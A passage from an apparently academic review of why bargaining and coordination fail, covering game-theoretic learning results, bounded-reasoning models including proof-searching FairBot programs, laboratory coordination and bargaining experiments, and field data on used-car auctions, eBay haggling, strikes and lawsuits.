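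Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that Nachbar asks players to learn too much. If B always goes to the other concert, B gets nothing either, so A need not learn to predict such behaviour from a rational opponent. Norman requires only that players can learn to predict play that is optimal given the players' beliefs, and shows that this is possible in many coordination games if players start with suitable beliefs. His reply weakens Nachbar's result where miscoordination is the main concern. He agrees that the problem remains in games like matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ.

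Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, prove a stronger result for such games. In their example, A and B each show one side of a penny every day. If the pennies match, B buys A a treat; otherwise, A buys B one. The sides they show determine which treat it is, such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

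In matching pennies, if A correctly predicts that B will show heads, A shows heads. But if B correctly predicts that, B shows tails. So both can predict well only if at least one of them is randomising. A rational player randomises only when it values both options equally, which requires its preferences to fit its prediction exactly. Foster and Young show that this has zero probability when preferences can fall anywhere in a continuous range. At least one player must therefore be predicting badly, and the full theorem extends this result to players who plan ahead. The players' average behaviour over a long period can still look like an equilibrium to an outsider.

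In a game like this, one player's loss is roughly the other's gain, so bad predictions do little harm to the two players combined. They could matter more in a larger dispute in which one side has to make much the same kind of guess about whether the other is bluffing, because a wrong guess there can start a fight.

### Where simple learning rules lead

Players who make small adjustments instead of predicting each other may never reach an equilibrium. A rule for adjusting is called uncoupled if a player responds to its own payoffs and the others' behaviour, but not to the others' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) prove in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule can guarantee reaching a Nash equilibrium, even if each game has only one. Most realistic rules are uncoupled because, as they point out, it is much easier to see what other people do than why they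 do it.

One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players in a ring, each trying to choose a different move from the next player. If every success has a payoff of 1, the only equilibrium is for all three to choose at random with equal probability. Suppose player 1 has drifted to choosing its first move 51 per cent of the time. If one of player 3's payoffs were 1.04 instead of 1, player 1's equilibrium probability would be about 51 per cent. Player 1 can't see player 3's payoffs, so a rule that keeps it at 51 per cent in that game must also keep it there when every payoff is 1. The same is true of the other two players, so no player's rule corrects its own drift. They show that some small disturbances then grow.

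The theorem covers rules that react smoothly to the current state of play. Some uncoupled rules still reach equilibrium in special families of games, and others stay near an equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it.

Simple rules can guarantee weaker kinds of equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, each player gets a recommended move from a shared signal, and nobody gains by disobeying it. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, nobody gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and always make the same move. Players can approach one of these equilibria by tracking how much better each move would have done in the past and more often choosing the moves they regret not making. No one has to send a signal, because the players' shared history serves as one.

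Neither kind of equilibrium has to be efficient. In the version of Chicken where standing firm against a yielding opponent pays 4, a signal might pick one of three outcomes with equal probability: A stands firm and B yields, B stands firm and A yields, or both stand firm. A player told to yield knows that the other will stand firm, so it obeys. A player told to stand firm thinks the other is equally likely to yield or stand firm, and expects 2 from either move. Neither gains by disobeying, although they collide a third of the time and average only about 1.67 each. If the signal told both to yield instead of colliding, the result would still be a correlated equilibrium with the same guarantee, and they would average about 2.67 each.

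A mediator who could see the payoffs might do better. Gilboa and Zemel show that it is easy to decide whether some correlated equilibrium pays everyone at least a given amount, if the game is small enough to write out in full. Games with many players may be too large for that. For those with a short description, *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard* (2015) proves that no fast method can always find a coarse correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one, unless NP-hard problems have fast solutions.

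### Thinking only a few steps ahead

Equilibrium analysis assumes that each player's expectations about the other are correct. Economists developed level-k models in the 1990s to describe people who reason for a few steps and then stop. A level-0 player follows a simple habit, often modeled as choosing at random. A level-1 player assumes the other player is level 0 and makes the best reply, a level-2 player assumes the other is level 1 and does the same, and so on.

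Suppose two players are dividing 100, and each demands 40, 50 or 60. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each player gets what it demanded, and otherwise both get nothing. Against an opponent who chooses at random, a demand of 40 always succeeds, while 50 succeeds two times in three and 60 only one time in three. The average payoffs are 40, about 33 and 20, so a level 1 player demands 40. Against someone who demands 40, the best demand is 60.

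| Level | Expects the other to demand | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40, 50 or 60 at random | 40 |
| **2** | 40 | 60 |
| **3** | 60 | 40 |
| **4** | 40 | 60 |

Two level-2 players both demand 60 and get nothing, because each expected the other to settle for 40. More thinking doesn't help, since two level-4 players also get nothing. Two level-3 players avoid this but leave 20 unclaimed. No player above level 0 ever demands 50, even though an even split is an equilibrium.

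All this depends on what level-0 players do. If they demanded 50 out of habit, the best reply would be 50 at every level and nobody would clash. So a level-k model can explain a conflict only if there is independent evidence of where people's reasoning starts.

In quantal response models, players make mistakes. They choose better moves more often than worse ones, and the larger the difference in payoff, the less likely the mistake. In the quantal response equilibrium that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, each player also correctly anticipates how often the other will make mistakes. The usual formula makes the probability of a move proportional to e raised to the power λ times its expected payoff, where λ measures how sensitive the player is to payoffs. Suppose that in a Stag Hunt a hare is always worth 2 and a shared stag is worth 3 to each player. If λ is 5, the players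 can be in equilibrium while hunting stag about 99 per cent of the time. If λ is 1, their mistakes make hunting stag too risky, and the only equilibrium has them doing it about 20 per cent of the time.

### Programs with a limited search for proofs

Programs that read each other's code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by checking for an exact copy, but a trivial difference in the code makes them defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) studies a less fragile program called FairBot. FairBot searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

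Two FairBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. This is counterintuitive because each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will go first, which suggests that both will run out of search time and defect. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he saw consider whether two FairBots would cooperate got it wrong at first, as he did himself.

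The explanation depends on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. By this theorem, a formal system that can prove the statement "if this claim has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that the two FairBots cooperate. If the claim had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, which would make the claim true. The system can prove this conditional statement from the programs' code. By Löb's reasoning, it can therefore prove that they cooperate, and both programs find the proof.

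The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point. Critch proves a version for proofs of limited length. This version also applies to programs with different code, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, and searches longer when the other's code is longer. Such programs can be designed so that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects.

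Critch's theorem therefore shows that bounded programs can cooperate without being identical. It guarantees that some search limit is long enough, but a practical program may not be able to search that far. The theorem also doesn't determine which settlement the programs choose, so two programs that insist on different splits can still end up in conflict.

### When a limit helps

Limited reasoning can also prevent conflict. Suppose two players will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times, with 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. In the last round, cooperating can't bring any later benefit, so both defect. Knowing this, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In equilibrium, players with unlimited memory defect in every round and get 100 each, when cooperating throughout would have given them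 300 each.

Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that this can change if the players have to use simple machines with a limited number of internal states. A machine that cooperates until the other player defects, and then defects forever, needs only two states. Defecting against it before the last round gains nothing overall, because the defector gets an extra 2 but loses at least 2 in later rounds. The only way to profit is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in round 100. A machine needs 100 states to count that far, so if neither player's machine can have more than 99, neither can exploit the other, and cooperation in all 100 rounds is an equilibrium. Neyman also found that machines able to count to the end can sustain nearly full cooperation in long games, if their number of states does not grow too fast with the number of rounds.

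The limit on machine size has to be real, because a player who could secretly use a larger machine would gain by defecting at the end. Two machines that always defect are still in equilibrium, however few states they have.

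## Laboratory experiments with people

An experimenter who sets the payoffs knows what the players could have earned, so if they leave with less, a better outcome existed. The experimenter can also change one possible cause of conflict while holding everything else fixed, which is impossible with a war. But the participants are mostly students playing for a few dollars, and conflict usually means only that the experimenter keeps some of the money.

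### Groups that slide to the worst equilibrium

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports a version of the Stag Hunt for groups of 14 to 16 people. Each player chose a level of effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. Pay depended on the player's own choice and on the lowest choice in the group. Each player earned $1.30 for the round if everyone chose 7, and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Someone who chose 7 when another player chose 1 earned $0.10. Any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and 7 is the best for everyone.

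The players' first choices varied widely. After the third round, the lowest choice in all seven groups was 1, and within ten rounds 72 per cent of the players were choosing 1. At that level they earned 46 per cent less than they could have. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) reports that the players were undergraduates at Texas A&M University and that a typical two-hour session could pay from $5.74 to $35.30.

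Confusion does not explain the result. When the experimenters removed the cost of effort, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 96 per cent of the players chose it by the fifth round. The experimenters then restored the cost. Although the same players had just seen their group succeed, 84 per cent of them were choosing 1 within five rounds.

Pairs did much better, and 12 of the 14 pairs who stayed together reached the best equilibrium. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is better than choosing 1 only when the chance that all of them choose 7 is above 50 per cent. Group size matters so much because a single partner has to be only more than 50 per cent likely to choose 7, while in a group of 16, each of the other 15 has to be more than 95 per cent likely to do so.

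*Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) pools this experiment with later ones. In the fifth round, everyone chose 7 in 86 per cent of pairs, 18 per cent of groups of three and no group of six or more. Weber also built groups of 12 by starting with two players and adding newcomers, who saw the results so far. Several of these groups stayed above the lowest choice, and some stayed at 7. No group that started with 12 players did this, nor did any group whose newcomers had not seen the earlier results.

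Clifton thought that rational parties were unlikely to coordinate on a bad equilibrium when a good one was available. These results suggest that he is mostly right about two parties who deal with each other repeatedly, but they support his view much less for larger groups.

The behavior of two strangers is harder to predict. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight Stag Hunt experiments, in which 970 people played with changing partners and could not talk. By the eighth round, nobody was hunting stag in two of the 18 treatments, while most people were hunting stag in the two treatments where stag was risk-dominant. When hare was risk-dominant, the share of people hunting stag ranged from 0% to 100% across individual sessions.

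A better predictor was how likely the partner could be to hunt hare before hunting stag became the worse choice. This probability was one-third in the earlier game where a hare was always worth 2. Dal Bó and colleagues call it the basin of attraction of stag, and the larger it was, the more people hunted stag. But among treatments where it lay between 0.1 and 0.5, the share of stag hunters in round eight still ranged from zero to 90 per cent. When the researchers had people play sixteen Stag Hunts at once, they also found less stag hunting at middling values than in the older experiments, so the setting seems to matter as well as the payoffs.

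Talking often helps people coordinate, although Aumann had doubted whether a promise to hunt stag was worth anything. *Counterfactual-based nudging and signaling promote more efficient coordination during group tasks* (2021) reviews this research and lists free talk before play among the changes that have made groups more efficient. In the paper's own experiment, players learned what they would have earned from other choices. The evidence that this helped was weak, but there was clear evidence that players could themselves move their group towards more efficient coordination. Weber notes that coordination stays difficult in large groups even when people can communicate.

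### When the good outcomes favour different people

In these games everyone wants the same equilibrium. Disputes are usually more like the concert game, where each good outcome favours a different player. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, review experiments on such games. In one, from 1993, Russell Cooper and co-authors had a row player and a column player choose between two options. If they matched, the player who favoured that option got 600 points and the other got 200. If they did not match, both got nothing. They matched on the row player's favourite in 19 per cent of games, as expected in the equilibrium where both players randomise. In that equilibrium, players fail to match more than 60 per cent of the time.

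Small changes to the game had large effects. When the row player chose first, the pair reached the row player's favourite outcome in 62 per cent of games, even though the column player could not see the choice. When the row player could send one non-binding message, they reached it in 96 per cent. A player can therefore sometimes gain Schelling's first-mover advantage without a real commitment, if both players treat that player as the leader, but someone must have given that player the lead. In an earlier experiment by the same team, letting both players send messages helped far less.

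People can also pick a leader by prejudice. Håkan Holm told Swedish players whether their partner was a man or a woman, and both sexes insisted more on their own preferred outcome when the partner was a woman. This helped mixed pairs to coordinate, at the women's expense, but made it harder for two women to coordinate because each insisted more.

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested how well a prominent label can help people coordinate. Players chose between options called X and Y and earned money only if they made the same choice. When every match paid both players $5, 76 per cent chose X, so two players picked at random would match 64 per cent of the time. In other versions, X paid one player more and Y paid the other more. When the payments were $5.10 and $5, the matching rate fell to 38 per cent. It was 46 per cent when the larger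 payment was $6 and 47 per cent when it was $10, still below the 50 per cent expected if both players tossed coins.

The players failed in different ways. At $5.10, those whom X favoured were less likely to choose it than those whom it did not, so people were tending to defer to each other. At $6 and $10, most players on both sides chose their own favourite. Level-k reasoning can produce this reversal. Suppose each player thinks the other has a slight instinctive pull towards their own favourite and will choose it 52 per cent of the time. The average payoffs are then:

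| Larger payment | Choosing the other's favourite | Choosing one's own favourite |
|---|---|---|
| **$5.10** | **$2.60** | $2.45 |
| **$6** | $2.60 | **$2.88** |
| **$10** | $2.60 | **$4.80** |

A player who thinks one step ahead defers when 10 cents are at stake and insists when a dollar is. If both players think this way, they fail to coordinate in every row.

Like any level-k explanation, this one needs independent support. It gives the right reversal only if the starting figure is between about 50.5 and 54.5 per cent. A more direct test of how far people think ahead is a guessing game that Rosemarie Nagel ran in the 1990s. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects random guesses, averaging 50, says 33. Someone who expects everyone else to say 33 says 22, and in equilibrium everyone says 0. Nagel's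 players clustered near 33 and 22, and very few started at 0. So most people seem to stop after a step or two, although this doesn't show that players in the game with X and Y stopped for the same reason. In a rival account, players ask what would be best for them as a team. Isoni and colleagues, who describe this account, think people may use both kinds of reasoning.

A more realistic design gave the label a better chance of helping players coordinate. Two players saw a board with two discs, each worth some money, and secretly claimed one or both. If they both claimed the same disc, they got nothing. In some games one disc lay near each player's base, which suggested an obvious division, while in others the positions didn't suggest one. The table shows the average share of the available money that players earned.

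| Values of the two discs | No hint | One disc near each player |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal** | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| **6 and 5** | 48.6% | 64.8% |
| **8 and 3** | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| **10 and 1** | 35.0% | 36.9% |

The hint raised agreement by almost 38 percentage points when following it put neither player at a disadvantage, but hardly at all when it meant accepting a tenth of what the other player got. The players might have disliked the inequality, or each might have wanted the larger share. Isoni and colleagues separated these motives with the pizza night game, in which the same player gets more whichever way the two coordinate. Agreement was less common than with equal payoffs but more common than in the ordinary conflict game, even when one player got 17 and the other 4. People were fairly willing to accept a bad share when there was no better one to hold out for.

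### Two ideas of an equal split

Stastny and colleagues worried about parties who want to be fair but disagree about what that means. Alvin Roth and several co-authors had already built such a disagreement into an experiment. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives a player a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize, which is $20 for one player and $5 for the other. If they can't agree on a division before time runs out, neither gets anything.

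If two players split 100 lottery tickets equally, they would have the same chance of winning, but the tickets would be worth $10 on average to the player with a $20 prize and $2.50 to the player with a $5 prize. Giving the player with the smaller prize 80 tickets would make each share worth $4 on average. Nash's bargaining solution, which ignores the scale of each player's payoffs, gives each player 50 tickets whatever the prizes are.

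Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied who knew both prizes. When the player with the $5 prize did not know the other's prize, agreements tended towards 50 tickets each. When that player did know, agreements moved towards equal expected winnings. So players appealed to the standard that favoured them once they had the facts to support it. Disagreement was more common when the players did not know how much the other knew. In that case, a player with the $20 prize may be unable to tell whether someone demanding 80 tickets knows both prizes and feels entitled to that share, or is bluffing.

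Judith Mehta and co-authors used playing cards to test whether people would divide money equally or according to who owned the cards. Two players had to pool four aces to win £10, and each demanded a share without consulting the other. When each had contributed two aces, 95 per cent of players demanded £5. Demands varied more when one player had contributed three aces and the other had contributed one. Of the players with one ace, 48 per cent still demanded £5 and 33 per cent asked for only £2.50. Of the players with three aces, 52 per cent demanded £5, 24 per cent demanded £6 and 12 per cent demanded £7.50.

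If one player demanded £6 or more and the other demanded £5, both got nothing. On these figures, at least 17 per cent of randomly matched pairs would have ended up with nothing, compared with at most 10 per cent when the aces were evenly shared. The loss would have been larger if more of the players with three aces had held to their claim. Most gave it up, and the most common compromise was a round number between the amounts the two principles implied.

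### Learning one's side before or after reading the case

Parties to a lawsuit may disagree because each knows something the other does not, or because each interprets the same evidence in their own favor. In real cases these causes are hard to tell apart. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, separated them by staging a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist claims $100,000 from a car driver after a collision. Both participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. A Texas judge had already set an award, unknown to both, that would apply if they failed to settle. Delay cost both sides money. Before negotiating, each privately predicted the award and said what settlement a neutral person would think fair.

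Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before they read the case file, and others learned afterwards. Of the pairs who learned their roles first, 28 per cent failed to settle, compared with 6 per cent of those who read the file first. The plaintiff's and defendant's predictions of the award differed by an average of about $18,500 in the first group and about $7,000 in the second.

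The two conditions differed only in whether participants learned their side before or after reading the testimony. In both, the two sides had the same documents, faced the same judge and paid the same costs, and they knew which side they were on by the time they negotiated, so they had the same reasons to bluff or hold out. If private information, a taste for risk or hard bargaining were causing the impasses, both conditions would produce about the same number. Only participants who knew their side beforehand could read the testimony as an interested party, noticing and remembering whatever helped them. The difference in impasses therefore measures self-serving bias, a tendency to confuse what is fair or likely with what suits oneself. Participants had a reason to avoid this bias, since they could earn a bonus for predicting the award accurately.

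These parties have the same information but different beliefs, which Harsanyi's definition of rationality does not allow. Like any mutual optimism, the bias prevents a deal once it exceeds the cost of failing to settle.

*Debiasing Biased Litigants* (1997) reports an attempt to remove the bias. Some participants read about the bias and then wrote down the weaknesses of their own case before they negotiated. Of the pairs who did this, 4 per cent reached an impasse, compared with 35 per cent of those who did not. The exercise gave participants no new facts about the case, so the result supports the claim that the bias causes impasses as well as the use of the exercise to prevent them.

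*Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) found a similar pattern in a simulated labour dispute, where failure to settle led to a strike that was costly for both sides. Strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of a fair outcome were more biased. This is only a correlation, but a second experiment varied how much background information the negotiators received, and more information made their judgments more biased. Hicks had written that adequate knowledge would always make a settlement possible, but extra knowledge seems to have given these negotiators more arguments for their own side.

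### When one side knows what there is to divide

*An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information* (Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher, 1991) tested the effect of private information by having pairs divide a sum that only one player knew. The other player knew how likely each possible sum was. The logic is the same as for A's risky demand in the earlier war example.

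If the sum is equally likely to be $10 or $2, an uninformed player can always get $2 by demanding it. Demanding nearly $10 works half the time, for an average of almost $5, but means accepting a strike whenever the sum is $2. If the two possible sums are instead $10 and $8, the player has no reason to risk a strike, because demanding $8 always works and yields more than demanding nearly $10 does on average. In general, given that the informed player may lie, strikes can be part of an efficient arrangement only if the large sum multiplied by its probability exceeds the small sum.

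Forsythe and colleagues compared games of both kinds and found that this condition was very helpful in explaining when strikes occurred. This result supports the view that private information causes conflict among people, as it does in theory, but only under certain payoffs. However, the players differed considerably in altruism and in their attitude to risk.

Colin Camerer, Gideon Nave and Alec Smith later let pairs bargain more freely. Only one player knew the sum to be shared, which ranged from $1 to $6, and the two had ten seconds to agree by moving markers on a screen. Pairs failed to agree less often as the sum grew, as the theory of private information implies. No equilibrium of this game is both equal and efficient for every sum, so the players also had to settle tacitly whether to favour equality or efficiency. They split small sums equally, and most results for large sums were close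 to what one of the two principles implied. Private information and equilibrium selection can therefore both affect the same negotiation.

Private information on both sides need not waste much of the possible gain from trade. *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* describes eight experiments in which a buyer and a seller, each with a private valuation, submitted written prices and traded if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Myerson and Satterthwaite had proved that no procedure can capture every worthwhile trade in this setting. This mechanism also has many equilibria, some of them very wasteful, yet the participants captured a large part of the possible gains. Their bids resembled one equilibrium in which each side shades its price by a simple linear rule. When all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, that equilibrium misses trades with a gain below 0.25 but still captures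 84 per cent of the total possible gain. When people bargain face to face or in free text, experimenters have usually found fewer disagreements than theory predicts, because people reveal more than a purely selfish bargainer would.

### Power that shifts between rounds

Commitment problems are harder to study in a laboratory because the experimenter normally enforces whatever the players agree. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Dustin Tingley (2011) let agreements last only one round and changed the players' strength between rounds. Tingley's model predicts that a longer future makes cooperation harder, whereas in most repeated games it makes cooperation easier.

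When power is shifting, a longer future can make war harder to avoid, because the declining side has more to lose from its decline. The earlier example shows this if every round brings a new prize and a war decides who gets all the prizes from then on. As before, war costs each side 0.2, and A's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 after the first round. If there is a 25 per cent chance of each further round, A expects 0.87 from war today and can get up to 1.05 from peace, so B can buy A off. If the chance is 50 per cent, A expects 1.4 from war and at most 1.2 from peace, so B cannot buy A off. In Tingley's experiments, with money at stake, raising the chance of another round led to more inefficient outcomes.

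Kai Quek's *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017) compared both of Fearon's mechanisms, commitment problems and private information. A commitment problem sharply increased fighting. When power was shifting, also giving players private information made no significant difference. This fits Powell's suspicion that scholars have leaned too heavily on private information, but any effect of private information would have been hard to detect here because the players already had a strong reason to fight.

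### How much disagreement is left

The effects that come with comparable before-and-after rates look like this.

| Change | Inefficient outcomes before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Groups of eight or more instead of pairs** | 14% | 100% |
| **One player gets 10 cents more than the other** | 36% | 62% |
| **Learning one's side before reading the case** | 6% | 28% |
| **Listing the weaknesses of one's own case** | 35% | 4% |

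These numbers don't give a reliable ranking of the causes, because the experiments also differed in other ways. A group that falls to the lowest effort still earns something, while two people who fail to match get nothing. Only the litigants could talk. The size of each effect also depends on how strong the experimenter made the treatment. Tingley could have made the shift in power smaller, and Forsythe and colleagues could have made the secret matter less. The table does show that changes that would be trivial in a standard analysis, such as 10 cents or the order in which people read two pieces of paper, can matter as much as anything in the theory of rational conflict.

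The rate at which people fail to agree is more useful when nobody has private information about the money and the experimenter enforces every deal. These conditions largely rule out Fearon's two mechanisms, private information and commitment problems, so most of the remaining failures must come from equilibrium selection, differing beliefs or limited reasoning.

When the mock litigants could talk freely and shared the same file, they failed to settle 6 per cent of the time if they had read the file without taking sides, and 28 per cent of the time if they had already taken sides. A meta-analysis by Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2004) found that responders in the ultimatum game, where one side makes a single offer, rejected 16 per cent of offers on average. When two people have to choose once, without communicating, between outcomes that favour different sides, they fail to coordinate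 about half the time. Repetition does not necessarily help. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, Sopher (1990) had people bargain over several periods about a sum that shrank with each delay. Both sides knew everything relevant, yet strikes were frequent and did not disappear with experience.

The remaining disagreement is therefore substantial, at between one negotiation in twenty and one in three when people can exchange offers, and more when they can't. This is an upper limit on what selection, beliefs and limited reasoning explain, because people who know how much money is at stake may still not know what the other person wants. A responder who turns down 15 per cent of the money may prefer nothing to an insulting offer, and the proposer could not have known that. Some of what looks like disagreement under full information therefore comes from private information about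 pride or fairness, which experimenters cannot give to participants. The mock lawsuit suffers least from this problem because people with the same mixture of tastes took part in both conditions, so it is the best evidence here that beliefs alone can prevent a deal.

### Small stakes, students and imposed rules

Critics often say that people would take more care if more money were at stake. In 2015, Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen repeated the game with X and Y with payments a tenth as large and three times as large. Larger stakes made people follow the label more when their interests coincided, but not when their interests conflicted. The highest payment was still only about $30, and participants seldom risk losing anything of their own. The instructions for one well-known version of the experiment, about choosing between skyscrapers in Chicago, asked people only to imagine that they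 were playing, according to the web appendix to *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*. These experiments therefore don't show how a government behaves when it could lose territory.

Students at one university also share habits that help them coordinate. Jackson and Xing (2014), in *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, ran online games with over 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Two of the outcomes were very unequal, and a third was equal but paid slightly less in total. When the researchers highlighted none of the outcomes, participants chose the equal one most often. Indian participants responded more when the researchers highlighted one of the unequal outcomes, while Americans responded more when they highlighted the equal one. A focal point that works within a student population may therefore fail between two parties who grew up with different focal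 points.

Firms and states also decide in committees, which could make coordination easier or harder. Stefania Sitzia and Jiwei Zheng had two-person teams, with no constituents to answer to, play some of the games with discs and labels. The teams made the focal choice more often than individuals did, especially when the payoffs were nearly equal.

The rules may be the largest difference between the laboratory and the world outside it. In the laboratory the experimenter decides who may speak, when time runs out and what happens after a refusal, and the players cannot call each other afterwards to save the deal. When Isoni and his co-authors let players see each other's claims and revise their own for 90 seconds, the players rarely missed out on money they could have had. They looked first for efficient divisions and then for the least unequal of these, and the position of the discs only influenced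 who got the larger share. Outside the laboratory, parties can often add time, bring in a mediator or propose a different procedure, which should make conflict rarer than in the silent games. But they can also lie about the stakes, break the agreement or hire someone whose job depends on not giving way, which the experiments above mostly rule out.

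## Records of sales, strikes, lawsuits and wars

In real disputes the parties set their own terms and risk their own money, so the usual objections to laboratory experiments, that they use students and small stakes, do not apply. But researchers do not know what each side would have accepted. When a sale fails, both sides may have missed a deal that would have benefited them, or the least the seller would accept may have been more than the item was worth to the buyer. The economist Bradley Larsen, in *The losses from failed negotiations*, observes that nearly all empirical studies of bargaining assume that parties never miss a worthwhile deal, so these studies cannot measure how often that happens.

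### Used cars

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen, 2020) studies a market where the two kinds of failure can be told apart. American dealers buy used cars at wholesale auctions from one another and from banks, rental firms and manufacturers. Each seller sets a secret minimum price. If the bidding stops below it, the highest bidder can negotiate with the seller through the auction house, usually by phone. Larsen had records of about 265,000 attempted sales between 2007 and 2010, including the offers made in negotiations that failed. About 35 per cent of the negotiations ended without a sale.

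Larsen uses the bidding to work out what the cars were worth to buyers. A dealer has no reason to drop out of a rising auction before the price reaches what the car is worth to them, so the bidding stops at about the second-highest bidder's value. Suppose two dealers bid, and each one's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between $5,000 and $8,000. The lower value, where the bidding stops, will average $6,000, and the higher will average $7,000. Larsen works backward from many thousands of final prices to the values that would produce them.

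Larsen infers sellers' values from their replies to the auction price, which serves as the buyer's first offer. If that price is $6,000, a seller who accepts must value the car at $6,000 or less, and one who walks away must value it at $6,000 or more. A seller who makes a counteroffer could value it at more or less than $6,000, so Larsen's results are ranges. For example, if 60 per cent of sellers accept and 10 per cent walk away, between 60 and 90 per cent value the car at $6,000 or less.

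He can then estimate how often the two sides failed to make a deal even though the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. This happened in about 17 to 24 per cent of all negotiations. More than half of the failed negotiations could have ended in a sale that benefited both sides. The failures cost the parties between 12 and 23 per cent of what they could have gained by trading.

The estimate assumes that neither side learns anything about the car's quality from the other's offers. If sellers were hiding defects, buyers might be right to walk away. Larsen thinks hidden defects matter little in these auctions, because the auction houses make sellers disclose information and the sellers usually haven't driven the cars. A seller can also bring an unsold car back and try again, so some of the gains counted as lost may only have been delayed.

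Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some loss is unavoidable when valuations are secret. Larsen calculates that the unavoidable loss in this market is only about $9 to $59 per negotiation. For cars sold by dealers, the parties lost a further $377 to $1,123. He suggests three possible reasons for this further loss. The parties may be playing a wasteful equilibrium, or alternating offers may be a poor procedure whatever equilibrium they play. The ideal procedure may also be too difficult for people to use, since it requires everyone to know how likely each possible valuation is.

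Private information could still be causing most of these failures. A seller who does not know the buyer's limit may gamble on a high price, as A did by demanding 0.8 in the earlier war example, even though a safer procedure exists. But how the talks are conducted also matters. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang compared the auction-house employees who relay offers and found that high performers were 22 per cent more likely to close a deal than low performers. The high performers helped the parties agree faster, rather than pressing those who disagreed to carry on.

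### Haggling on eBay

Even more negotiations fail on eBay, where sellers can invite buyers to make an offer below the listed price. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake and colleagues, 2018) examined 88 million such listings from 2012 and 2013. About 25 million led to bargaining, in which each side could make up to three offers. Of these negotiations, 45 per cent ended in agreement.

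Many of the rest probably had no bargaining range, since anyone can make a low offer with almost no effort. *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?* (Freyberger and Larsen, 2025) estimates that, for the median product on eBay, 37 per cent of negotiations fail even though the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The equivalent figure for used cars is about 21 to 27 per cent. Less is lost when a negotiation fails on eBay, because the average listing is priced at about $95 and a disappointed buyer can often find another seller.

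In the published version of their eBay study (2020), Backus and colleagues report that a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement, as theory predicts for parties who know everything relevant. Private information can explain why others end late or not at all. Yildiz's model of optimists who expect to learn also predicts late agreement. But no existing model explains why people match each other's concessions gradually, or why they like to split the difference between the last two offers. People were more likely to accept a halfway offer than some offers that would have given them more money.

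The halfway point seems to work as a focal point, much as an equal split did in the laboratory. Negotiations can still fail because the halfway point depends on the earlier offers and a seller can refuse to move. Among negotiations that ended with the seller's second reply, sellers who accepted had been cutting their price by about $13 per offer, while those who refused had been cutting it by less than $6. Buyers had raised their offers by more in the failed talks than in the successful ones. The sellers who refused may have been bargaining too hard, or they may have valued the items more.

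Backus and colleagues also found that people haggle longer over expensive items, probably because making an offer takes the same effort whatever the price. They see this as a reason for caution about laboratory experiments, which usually involve small sums.

### Strikes

Before economists had data on individual offers, most of their field research on bargaining concerned strikes. Peter Cramton and Joseph Tracy studied more than 5,000 wage negotiations involving large American bargaining units between 1970 and 1989. Roughly one in ten led to a strike. In nearly half, employees kept working under the terms of the expired contract while talks continued, which Cramton and Tracy call a holdout. Most negotiations therefore involved a dispute, usually a holdout, which is cheaper than a strike.

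The length of strikes can be used to test whether they happen because only the firm knows how profitable it is. An unprofitable firm can show that it is unable to pay by enduring a strike that a profitable firm would rather end. If this is why strikes happen, longer strikes should end in lower wages. In 1989, Sheena McConnell found a small effect of this kind in American contracts, but a year later David Card found no such pattern in Canadian contracts.

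Even a clear result would not settle the question, because wages would also fall with the length of the strike if strikes wear unions down, as Hicks thought.

### Lawsuits

Between 80 and 92 per cent of cases settle before trial, according to *Insurance companies and their lawyers tend to evaluate the value of claims* (2008), a note by the law firm Harper Grey. In *Let's Not Make a Deal*, Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008) studied 2,054 cases that went to trial or arbitration after each side refused the other's proposal. The researchers counted a refusal as an error if the party did no better than it would have by accepting.

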